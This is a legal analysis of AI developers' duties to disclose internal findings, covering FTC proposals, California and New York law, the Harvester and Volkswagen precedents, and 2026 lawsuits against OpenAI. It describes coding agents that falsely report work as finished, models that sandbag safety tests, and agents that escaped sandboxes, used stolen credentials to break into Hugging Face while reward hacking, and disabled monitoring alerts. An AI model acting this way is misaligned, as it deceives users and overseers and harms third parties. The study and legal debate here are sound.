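International Harvester made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors after 1939, with the fuel tank above and behind the engine, in front of the driver. Engine heat could boil the gasoline. If a driver loosened the cap on a hot tractor, a jet of fuel might shoot out, up to 20 feet high according to the complaint, and the engine could ignite it. The record contained more than 90 of these incidents. Twelve people suffered significant burns, and one of them died. The company acknowledged two more deaths that might have had the same cause.

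Harvester learned of the problem partly through its own tests. Reports of incidents began to arrive in 1955, and its engineers started systematic testing to find the cause. The first report of an injury came in 1957. In 1958 the company described the danger to its dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on to customers. In 1963, as injured drivers began to sue, it added a warning to its manuals, but only for new tractors and without mentioning that fuel could erupt. It added a warning label in 1976, when it had almost stopped making gasoline tractors. It did not write to customers until August 1980, when it sent about 630,000 of them a letter explaining the danger and offering a free new cap. The whole program cost about $2.8 million, less than $5 a customer.

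The FTC issued its complaint that October. An administrative judge found in 1982 that Harvester's silence was both deceptive and unfair, but in December 1984 the commissioners upheld only the finding of unfairness. Twelve known injuries among 1.3 million tractors is a rate of less than 0.001% over more than 40 years. The majority thought a tractor this safe was fit for ordinary use, and therefore that Harvester had implied nothing false by selling it without a warning.

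On unfairness, the commissioners found that the injuries were few but severe and that a warning would have cost little by comparison. Whether drivers could have avoided the injuries was a harder question, because their manuals had long told them to leave the cap alone. But farmers had loosened caps for years, to check the fuel or stop a hissing noise, without incident. The commissioners concluded that people who know of a precaution may still not know why they need to take it. They issued no order because Harvester had already done what one would have required in its 1980 letter, and it no longer made gasoline tractors.

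Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that the silence was unfair but thought it was also deceptive. She cited older cases in which the FTC had found it deceptive to stay silent about hidden hazards, and objected that accident figures gathered after a sale should not change the meaning of an implied promise of safety made at the time. The majority replied that the 40-year accident record was the best available measure of a risk that had existed all along, and that without such a record it would use the best indirect evidence it could find. For a new AI model, that evidence may well be the developer's own tests.

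This is the closest precedent for a rare, known fault in an AI model. The company had learned of the fault through complaints and its own testing, its customers had little chance of discovering it, and the product otherwise worked. The FTC never alleged that the tractors were defective. A developer therefore could not defeat an unfairness claim merely by showing that its model has no defect in the legal sense, so the argument for a duty no longer needs one of its five premises. The comparison is weakest on harm. The commissioners said that cost-benefit analysis was especially likely to favor disclosure where silence led to serious bodily injury, and that they would not impose millions of dollars in costs "to prevent a bruised elbow". Most lies and faked results from a coding agent waste time and money rather than injure anyone.

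### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed to apply its deception rules to the way companies design AI systems. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have marketed their systems, explicitly or by implication, as aiming for the best output they can produce. It concludes that a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other objective has misled its customers, whatever its motive.

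According to the law firm Steptoe, the proposal's main example is a model secretly trained to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices. Another is a company that quietly adjusts its outputs to comply with a state law such as Colorado's, which makes AI developers liable for discriminatory outcomes. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing the objective, but according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

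The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations, which are wrong answers caused by a model's technical limits. The faked work in Case B falls somewhere between a hallucination and deliberate steering. Nobody at the company wanted the agent to fake results, and it probably learned to do so because part of its training rewarded work that only looked finished. The FTC's theory requires a difference between the objective a company advertises and the one it chose. A developer that did not want the behavior can answer that it aimed for honest work and fell short.

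That answer becomes less convincing after the developer has counted the fakes. Suppose its staff trace them to a particular training task and keep the task because it raises the agent's benchmark scores. They have chosen performance over honesty, and if the company doesn't tell customers, its conduct looks much more like what the proposal describes. An investigator would need internal documents to prove it. Section 5 itself also doesn't make the proposal's distinction between deliberate and unwanted behavior, since none of the three elements of deception requires intent.

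The proposal drew strong objections, but most are weaker when applied to faked work than to ideological bias. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) supports disclosure in principle but argues that the FTC has inferred one uniform promise from slogans that nobody takes literally, such as "Meet your thinking partner". The proposal cites a finding that users accept over 90% of AI outputs without checking them. Sayyed says this may show that people rely on the outputs, but not what they expect of a model's training. He would limit the theory to facts that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. That limit would still cover an agent's report that it converted a set of tests, because someone can check whether it did.

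In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, saying it violates free speech. They argue that every model reflects its developer's choices, so there is no unaltered, accurate version to compare it with. But they accept that individual factual statements in an output can be right or wrong, and that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims.

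The commissioners voted 2–0 to release the proposal for public comment (FTC, 2026), and comments closed on July 31. No final version had appeared by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the agency reads existing law and would create no new obligation.

Meanwhile, Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that the FTC had opened an investigation of the two developers and METR, an evaluation group, earlier in the year. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) followed in October. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments. This makes it closer to case D than to case B.

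The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been wary of the unfairness test. In 2024 he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the FTC had to prove substantial and unavoidable injury. The FTC set that settlement aside in December 2025. Under his leadership, the agency would probably want evidence of customers' actual losses before it called silence about faked work unfair.

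### California's duty to disclose

California buyers can sue for themselves, and many of the leading US cases on silent sellers come from there. In *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a state appeals court listed four situations in which silence can amount to fraud:

- the defendant owes the plaintiff special loyalty, as a trustee or a lawyer does;
- the defendant alone knows material facts that the plaintiff does not;
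- the defendant actively conceals a material fact;
- the defendant tells part of the story and suppresses the rest.

Unless one side owes the other a duty of loyalty, the two must also have had some dealings with each other, such as a sale. An AI developer rarely owes its customers such a duty, and active concealment requires more than silence, such as deleting test records or falsely denying a problem that customers report. A claim about an unpublished internal finding would therefore most naturally rest on the developer's exclusive knowledge. Courts often interpret "exclusive" loosely, asking whether the seller knew much more than buyers could reasonably find out.

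If exclusive knowledge alone created a duty to disclose, sellers would have to reveal nearly every material defect they discovered. California courts have resisted that result. In *Daugherty v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2006), car owners complained of an engine defect that caused oil leaks, often after the warranty had expired. The appeals court found that Honda had no duty to disclose the defect, because the owners had alleged no safety hazard and Honda had made no statement that the defect contradicted. The Ninth Circuit followed in *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012). It held that once the warranty has expired, a manufacturer that has made no misleading statement has to disclose only safety problems. The buyers said their laptops' faulty power connections could start fires, but they did not explain how.

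State appeals courts had already let buyers pursue claims over defects that endangered no one. *Collins v. eMachines* (2011) concerned computers with a chip that could corrupt their owners' data, and *Rutledge v. Hewlett-Packard* (2015) concerned laptop screens that went dim or dark. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit interpreted these rulings as allowing a claim without a safety hazard if the omitted fact is material, the defect is central to the product's function, and one of the *LiMandri* situations applies. *Hodsdon* concerned a claim that chocolate labels should mention child and slave labor in the cocoa supply. The buyer lost because the labor practices, however repugnant, did not affect how the chocolate functioned as chocolate.

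*Hodsdon* left open whether *Wilson* was still good law, and the Yamaha decision a year earlier had listed an unreasonable safety hazard as an element of the claim. Federal judges in California can therefore find authority for requiring a safety hazard or for not requiring one. They also disagree about how badly a defect must impair a product's central function, and some have required that the defect make the product unusable.

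The California Supreme Court's *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024) left that dispute open, but it allows one party to a contract to sue the other for concealing facts during the contract if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract and the concealment creates a risk that the parties did not reasonably contemplate when they signed. A customer who subscribed before the developer discovered the faked work might use this ruling to sue over the developer's later silence.

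### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's General Business Law section 349 prohibits deceptive practices aimed at consumers. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), two union funds said their bank had not told them that it would pay no interest on part of their deposits. The state's highest court held that a business need not find out what each customer wants to know, but it distinguished cases where the business alone has material information relevant to the consumer and does not provide it. New York's approach is close to California's exclusive-knowledge rule but does not require a safety hazard or a central defect. The buyer must still show that the omission would mislead a reasonable consumer.

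European law comes closer to a positive duty to disclose. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader may not omit, hide, or provide unclearly or too late material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if doing so is likely to change that decision. The consumer does not have to point to a safety hazard or to an earlier statement that the silence made misleading. When a web page or advertisement gives people enough detail to buy, the product's main characteristics automatically count as material. The directive allows for limits of space and time, and it covers only information consumers need, not everything they might like to know.

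Britain kept the same basic rule after leaving the EU and moved it into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced the earlier regulations in April 2025. The new act is stricter about invitations to purchase, because a trader who leaves required information out of one acts unfairly even if nobody can show that the omission would have changed a buyer's decision.

### Business buyers and remedies

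Most people who use coding agents do so for work, and their employers often pay. But many of these laws were written for people buying products for personal or household use.

| Law | Can a business buyer rely on it? | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Not directly, but the FTC can act on behalf of small businesses | Orders to change conduct; refunds in some cases |
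| California Consumers Legal Remedies Act | No, only individuals buying for personal, family or household use | Damages, punitive damages, injunctions, legal fees |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Sometimes, but courts have turned away companies suing over negotiated contracts | Refunds and injunctions; civil penalties in government suits |
| California law of fraud | Yes | Damages, including punitive damages |
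| New York section 349 | Sometimes, if the seller's conduct affects consumers at large | Actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and up to $1,000 for willful violations |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | Damages, price reduction or an end to the contract; fines |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | No | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

Federal consumer protection can extend to businesses. An FTC staff post warns that companies selling access to AI models could undermine the privacy of their customers, including small businesses and enterprise users. It also warns that a material omission can be as serious as a broken promise. But its example is an app whose maker claimed that facial recognition stayed off until users activated it, which was true only in some places. That was a half-truth, so the post only weakly supports a duty to disclose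 a finding on a subject the company has never mentioned.

In New York the union funds could sue, although they were not individual shoppers, because the bank had dealt with them as it would with any customer opening an account. By that reasoning, a small firm that subscribes to a coding agent on standard terms has a fair chance of being able to sue, while a bank that negotiates its own contract for the agent has very little. California's consumer statute excludes both, along with freelance programmers who use the agent for work. Courts there also disagree about whether software counts as a "good or service" under the statute.

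The European omission rules likewise protect only people acting outside their trade or profession, so they may help a hobbyist but not a company buying a thousand licenses. Some national contract law also protects business buyers. Since 2016, France's Civil Code has required a contracting party to share information it knows would be decisive for the other party's consent, if the other party is legitimately unaware of it or relies on the party that has it. This duty applies between businesses, and a contract cannot exclude it. English law has no such general rule, and a business buyer there usually has a claim only if the seller made a false statement or broke a contractual promise.

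Even a successful claim may not recover much money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds directly from a court. The agency can still seek them after its own proceedings, but only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. For private buyers, subscription terms may require individual arbitration or cap the developer's liability. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, buyers can recover what they paid but not the cost of repairing faulty software, which may be the larger loss.

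### The duty in case B

Suppose the developer in case B, whose coding agent faked 4 of 100 hard tasks, has told customers nothing about how honestly the agent reports on its work.

Harvester avoided a finding of deception because the harm was rare, but the developer in case B cannot make that argument. Fewer than one tractor in 100,000 was involved in a known injury from erupting fuel in four decades. Even if the agent fakes results on only 1.6% of hard tasks, the bottom of the confidence interval, a programmer who gives it 200 such tasks a year has about a 96% chance of receiving at least one faked result. The harm in case B is much milder, but it will reach nearly every heavy user.

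The FTC could therefore argue that anyone who sells a coding agent implies that its reports of finished work are generally true. The developer would answer that everybody expects AI to make mistakes, and the agency would probably need a survey or similar evidence of what buyers understand. I am more cautious about the bolder theory that the agent's own message, "finished", is a false statement by the company.

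Ferguson compares agents to tools whose users and makers remain responsible for what the tools do. The Harvester decision confirms that deception law also protects choices about how to use a product after buying it. But the theory is untested, and it would make every false output a potential violation.

Unfairness fits the facts better. Using the earlier illustrative figures, a customer who would start checking if told the rate loses 87 hours a year because the developer stays silent. If there are 10,000 such customers, they lose 870,000 hours a year in total. Under the FTC's test, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people. The developer has already counted the fakes, so telling customers would cost it far less than Harvester's letters and gas caps.

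The developer's best defense is that customers could have protected themselves. It probably tells them in its terms that AI makes mistakes and that they should review the AI's work. Harvester gave similarly sound advice about the fuel cap in its manuals, but the commissioners found it inadequate because it did not explain the danger. A programmer who reads a general reminder to check the agent's work doesn't learn from it that the agent may report work it never did. The defense is stronger against a large software company, which could run 100 test tasks of its own before buying, than against a freelancer.

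In California, the result would depend heavily on whether the judge follows *Wilson* or *Collins*. A judge who follows *Wilson* would dismiss the claim, because faked work usually endangers nobody. One who follows *Collins* might well let it proceed, because an agent that silently skips work is much like a computer that silently corrupts data. The developer could reply that an agent that does honest work on 96% of hard tasks still performs its central function. The developer's knowledge would also look less exclusive if an independent tracker had published a similar rate of faked work.

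A New York subscriber on standard terms would have a somewhat easier case, because only the developer knows the test result and the failure rate affects how a customer should use the product. The duty to disclose is clearest when the buyer is a hobbyist in the EU or Britain. Whether an agent accurately reports what it has done is plausibly one of its main characteristics, and an average consumer arguably needs to know about a 4% failure rate before paying for the agent.

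To satisfy any of these rules, the developer would have to tell customers roughly how often the agent faked work, on what kind of tasks, and in how many runs. This information would have to be somewhere customers would see it before subscribing, so a sentence deep in a system card would probably not be enough.

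## Safety claims that internal findings contradict

AI developers usually make public statements about safety, in system cards, safety policies and blog posts. A company that speaks about a subject doesn't have to tell buyers everything it knows, but it may not leave out a fact if the omission makes its statement misleading. Breaking this half-truth rule can support a lawsuit where saying nothing at all would not.

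The classic example is *Junius Construction v. Cohen* (1931). The seller of a plot of land told the buyer about two planned streets nearby, but not about a third that might cut the plot in half. New York's highest court left open whether the seller had to mention planned streets at all, but held that a seller who mentions some must also disclose the important ones.

The rule also covers statements that go out of date. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller who learns before a sale that a statement it made to the buyer is no longer true must correct it. If each monthly renewal of an AI subscription counts as a new sale, a developer that publishes a system card in January and then learns that part of it is no longer true may need to correct it before the February payment.

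Penalties can be large when a state enforces the rule. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The company's instructions and brochures described some complications but left out more serious ones. The trial judge found that the company had known about the more serious complications since it launched the products, and set the penalty at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

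### Facts, opinions and sales talk

A statement has to be fairly specific to count as misleading. Courts dismiss general boasts as sales talk, or "puffery", because no reasonable buyer would rely on them. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a case about advertisements for a slow-growing turf grass, the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a claim that a competitor could test and prove false.

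A developer that rates its model's risk as low is giving an opinion, which is not a lie merely because it turns out to be wrong. But under the Restatement, listeners who cannot see the facts may reasonably take an opinion to imply that the speaker knows of nothing inconsistent with it. A developer that calls a risk low while its own staff are investigating a serious incident may therefore mislead people without stating any false facts.

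The statements below are invented, but developers publish many like them.

| Statement | Type | A finding that could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Sales talk | Probably none |
| "We consider the risk of sabotage low" | Opinion | An unreported incident that points to a higher risk |
| "In our tests, the model did not lie to its operator" | Fact | The 12 lies in case A |
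| "The agent completed 90 of 100 hard tasks" | Fact | Four of the 90 were fakes, as in case B |
| "The model lacks the skill to help with a cyberattack" | Fact | The deliberate underperformance in case C |
| "We test under constant monitoring" | Fact | An agent that left its test environment unnoticed, as might happen in case D |

A buyer's case is much easier to make once the seller has published a number, such as the coding agent's score. The buyer then only has to show that the agent completed 86 tasks. Without a published number, a buyer in case B has to argue about what people expect from AI and what a seller implies by offering it.

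System cards contain many such numbers. Safety policies also contain checkable claims, but about procedures, such as which tests a model must pass before release and who monitors it during those tests. A company that breaks a promise about future conduct hasn't made a false statement unless it never meant to keep the promise. But "We monitor every test" describes current practice, and the company's own logs can show that it is false.

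Grander commitments are often too vague to check. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions he had negotiated with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring, including that safety "will be prioritized". If OpenAI made the same promise to its customers, they would struggle to prove that the company had broken it, because almost any company can point to a time it put safety first.

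The US Constitution protects research more strongly than advertising, so a developer might argue that a system card is research. California's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned letters and press releases in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated these as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers to protect its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case without deciding the question. A system card that a company publishes on the day it launches a product looks much like Nike's statements, though a technical paper about test methods would more plausibly count as research.

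Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private buyers also generally have to show that they relied on the misleading statement, and few customers read a system card before subscribing. The state's attorney general only has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state is a more likely plaintiff than a customer. It brought such a case in November 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

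OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

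OpenAI had told the models to hack, as the broadcaster KQED pointed out, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) reproduces a CNBC report in which OpenAI explained that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. They found that information, and the attack was therefore an extreme case of reward hacking that harmed a third party.

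Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The claims that follow come from his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They are allegations, and no court has tested them.

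Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that hundreds of agents coordinated it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, around 1,200 agents took part in a message board.

The statements that Bonta calls misleading are mostly about procedure. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout, and ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He claims that OpenAI actually failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

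He also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. He says the company builds protections against this into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers.

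Allegations of concealment tend to require actual knowledge, so it usually matters whether a company ignored a sign or missed it. But when the company has made a claim about its own monitoring, its ignorance can also count against it. If agents misused outsiders' computers for weeks without anyone at OpenAI noticing, that is evidence that its oversight was less than constant.

OpenAI could answer that even constant monitoring can miss things. Whether that answer works will depend on OpenAI's exact words and on how its monitoring operated. A promise of constant monitoring might be literally true if software scanned every run and failed to recognize the escape, but it was false if some runs went unmonitored.

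OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. CNBC reports that Bonta described the incidents as involving loss of control and access to outside networks and websites, and said OpenAI had not provided the details he needed to assess them.

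Without those details, the figure is hard to interpret. Eighty brief visits to public websites would be much less serious than 80 break-ins. The number of tests OpenAI ran also matters, since 80 escapes in a thousand runs would suggest much weaker control than 80 in a hundred million. Some of the incidents do sound grave. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding health information, and that swarms of them obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

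The dates also matter for the deception claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. Incidents that OpenAI discovered only in August can show that its June assurances were wrong, but not that it knew this when it made them. If it repeated them in September, that would be much harder to excuse.

### Misstatement, danger and silence

Bonta relies on the law of public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the complaint uses each of these three terms.

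The fraud claim covers OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety, and it is the part of the suit that uses internal findings to contradict what the company told the public. Bonta also counts the agents' deceptions as fraudulent acts by OpenAI, because they impersonated others and used stolen or falsified credentials to get into outside systems. This theory stretches consumer law much further, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password deceives the server's owner, who isn't buying anything from OpenAI.

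In the unfairness claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. That could be true even of a developer that had published nothing about safety.

The nuisance claim also rests on danger. In California, a public nuisance is something that, for example, harms health or interferes with the use of property, and that affects a considerable number of people at once. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI will probably reply that these fears are about the future and that the known victims are a limited number of organizations.

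Silence alone would probably not be enough for a nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. The court distinguished this promotion from merely selling the paint or failing to warn about it. California's case against OpenAI also starts from something the company did, namely running the tests.

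None of the claims Vinyas lists asserts an independent duty to publish internal findings. Bonta strongly criticizes OpenAI for a lack of transparency, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But a subpoena requires a company to answer the investigator who issued it, not to inform the public. Vinyas considers the stonewalling allegation damning if true, and thinks it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public posts about the importance of transparency. The complaint would again be that OpenAI's conduct did not match its statements.

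The case could still lead to a disclosure duty, though only for OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, and such an order might require it to report future escapes.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which go to public authorities and not to victims, although Barmann describes the money at stake as damages. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so much would depend on how the judge counts violations. If each misleading web page counted once, ten pages would cost at most $25,000. If the judge counted each reader instead, a single page read by a million Californians could cost up to $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the amount, limited by the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

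### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

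Pusateri's first point is a reasonable answer to the claims about danger. If every leading developer has trouble containing its agents, a court may hesitate to call one developer's tests unfair or a nuisance, though a whole industry can be careless. The point is a weak answer to the claim of deception, because a company that advertises constant oversight has to provide it, however badly its competitors are doing.

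The later reports also cannot make earlier assurances true, but they could limit how long any deception lasted, and they make it harder to argue that the company hid the problem after July.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following weekend, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court ruling or formal answer from OpenAI had appeared by early December, which is unsurprising because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

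### The nonprofit and eight-state suits

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a very different case in the same court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that they want to block the development of AI models by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also names Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as plaintiffs. The groups ask for a court order but no money.

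The nonprofits' opening argument accepts that the developers have been frank about the dangers and uses that frankness as evidence against them, which is nearly the reverse of a half-truth claim. Their examples include a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also list incidents in which agents acted without human control, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The nonprofits argue that if the developers knew all this and carried on, a court should stop them.

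This suit is therefore about danger, and more disclosure would not resolve it. Unlike the state of California, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. An advocacy group can sometimes do so by showing that it diverted staff time and resources to respond to the practice it is challenging, as California's highest court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The nonprofits will presumably have to prove something similar.

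By October, at least eight states had sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed on the same day, and Iowa's attorney general also accused the company of lying to her state's residents. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that most of the states' allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, including dangerous medical advice. But the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, and they cite the company's rogue agents as a foreseeable danger.

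People already use ChatGPT, so a false assurance about how OpenAI tests it could easily affect someone's decision to subscribe or to let a child use it. This gives the states an advantage over California, which has to explain why the public would care how OpenAI contains models that are not yet on sale. But whether testing is "adequate" is a matter of judgment, so the states will need either a more specific promise or evidence that OpenAI's own staff considered the testing inadequate.

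A suit that the Florida Attorney General filed in June similarly accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe. According to Barmann, Florida contends that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Such a claim doesn't require a damaging internal finding, because a company can mislead people by sounding sure of something it has not checked.

OpenAI's response to the October suits may become evidence because it contains a checkable claim about an internal investigation. OpenAI said that it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. It later admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The earlier statement could still be true if all the others were much less serious than the July incident, but it would be false if OpenAI already knew of a comparable one.

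### Volkswagen and case C

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the obvious precedent for case C, where the published safety rating rests on a sandbagged test. According to Ferrara, researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the cars on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency acted in 2015.

The following year the FTC brought a separate case over Volkswagen's advertising. It alleged that the company had sold or leased more than 550,000 cars in the United States by promoting them as "clean diesel" and claiming, for example, that they cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 90%. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen agreed in a settlement to set aside up to $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

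The advertising case is more useful for AI than the emissions case. No law prohibits a defeat device in an AI model, but the FTC didn't need a law against defeat devices to challenge Volkswagen's advertisements. It only had to allege that the company's claims about its cars were untrue and mattered to buyers.

Volkswagen's engineers, however, wrote the software that cheated, while the developer in case C wrote no such software and was itself fooled. Ferrara calls the first an engineered defeat device and the second an emergent one, and leaves open how the law should assign responsibility for a device that nobody installed.

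AI companies can also enter one model in a public test and release another. Ferrara recounts that in April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking of chat models, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different model to the public. LMArena later said that Meta had not interpreted its rules as it expected, and it changed the rules. Whatever its intentions, Meta chose which model to enter, so it was able to tell people about the difference.

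The origin of the cheating has little effect on whether a safety statement misleads, because a customer who reads that a model lacks dangerous skills forms the same false belief whether an engineer or the training process produced the low score. The FTC need not prove intent, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes one. Developers now know that models often recognize tests, so a developer that relies on one low score to state flatly that its model cannot help with a cyberattack may lack that basis from the start. It would be safer to say, "The model scored 12% on our test, and we found no sign of deliberate underperformance," if that was true at the time.

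The origin of a false score matters much more for blame. A company that honestly reported the score has not committed fraud, which generally requires knowledge or recklessness. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty for conduct that included lying to regulators. A comparable penalty would not be appropriate for a developer misled by its own model.

That protection ends when the developer discovers the sandbagging. If it then leaves the rating in place to attract customers, its position is much closer to Volkswagen's. Even without knowing the right rating, it can withdraw the old one or add a note that the model appears to have underperformed on purpose. The half-truth rule requires no more than this, and a two-sentence note would probably be enough.

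Bonta would go further and treat the model's deception as the company's own. At his press conference, he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). If courts accept his argument that agents' impersonations count as OpenAI's fraud, a state could argue that a sandbagging model has deceived the public on its developer's behalf. The developer would then be responsible for the deception even though the model had deceived it first. The ordinary rule is fairer because it holds the developer responsible for what it publishes and for failing to correct it.

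A buyer in case C would still have to show that the rating was material. Most of the harm from Volkswagen's extra pollution fell on people who had not bought the cars, but the company's claims still mattered to buyers, many of whom had chosen a diesel because they wanted a clean car. A hospital or government agency might likewise choose an AI supplier partly for its safety rating, though an individual programmer might never have looked at it.

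### Does the rule reward silence?

Suppose two developers sell coding agents that fake their results on 4% of hard tasks. One publishes a long system card that describes its agent as honest about its work and omits the 4% figure. The other publishes just a price list. Only the first has told a half-truth, although its customers probably know more about their agent than the second developer's customers know about theirs. This seems perverse, and a cautious lawyer might advise every client to publish less.

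The recent lawsuits give the objection some force, because developers that had kept their findings and warnings private would have given their opponents less to quote. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The nonprofits drew much of their introduction from the developers' public warnings.

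Businesses do stay quiet for such reasons. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies with climate targets and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicize them. Commentators call this "greenhushing", and one common explanation is that companies fear being accused of greenwashing.

The usual reply, that the rule penalizes only misleading statements, is correct about deception. If the developer with the system card had added the 4% figure, its customers would have had no half-truth to complain about. But disclosing that figure could also help a customer prove that the developer knew of a defect, or help a state prove that it knew of a danger. Candor therefore still carries a legal risk that the developer with the price list avoids.

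Saying nothing also has risks, though. Large customers ask suppliers about safety before they sign, and a false answer is misrepresentation. A developer that refuses to answer may lose the sale. Silence also doesn't protect a developer from legal claims based on danger. If OpenAI had never promised anyone constant oversight, California would have had no claim about misleading statements, but it could still have argued that the tests were unfair and a nuisance.

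Developers worried about lawsuits are more likely to make their safety claims vague than to stop making them. A developer can replace "we monitor every test" with "we take monitoring seriously", keep most of the commercial benefit and give a court almost nothing to check. Customers would lose the most useful sentences in a system card. The half-truth rule cannot restore them, but statutes that require developers to publish specific safety information can, because they remove the option of saying nothing.

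## The duty to warn people who could be hurt

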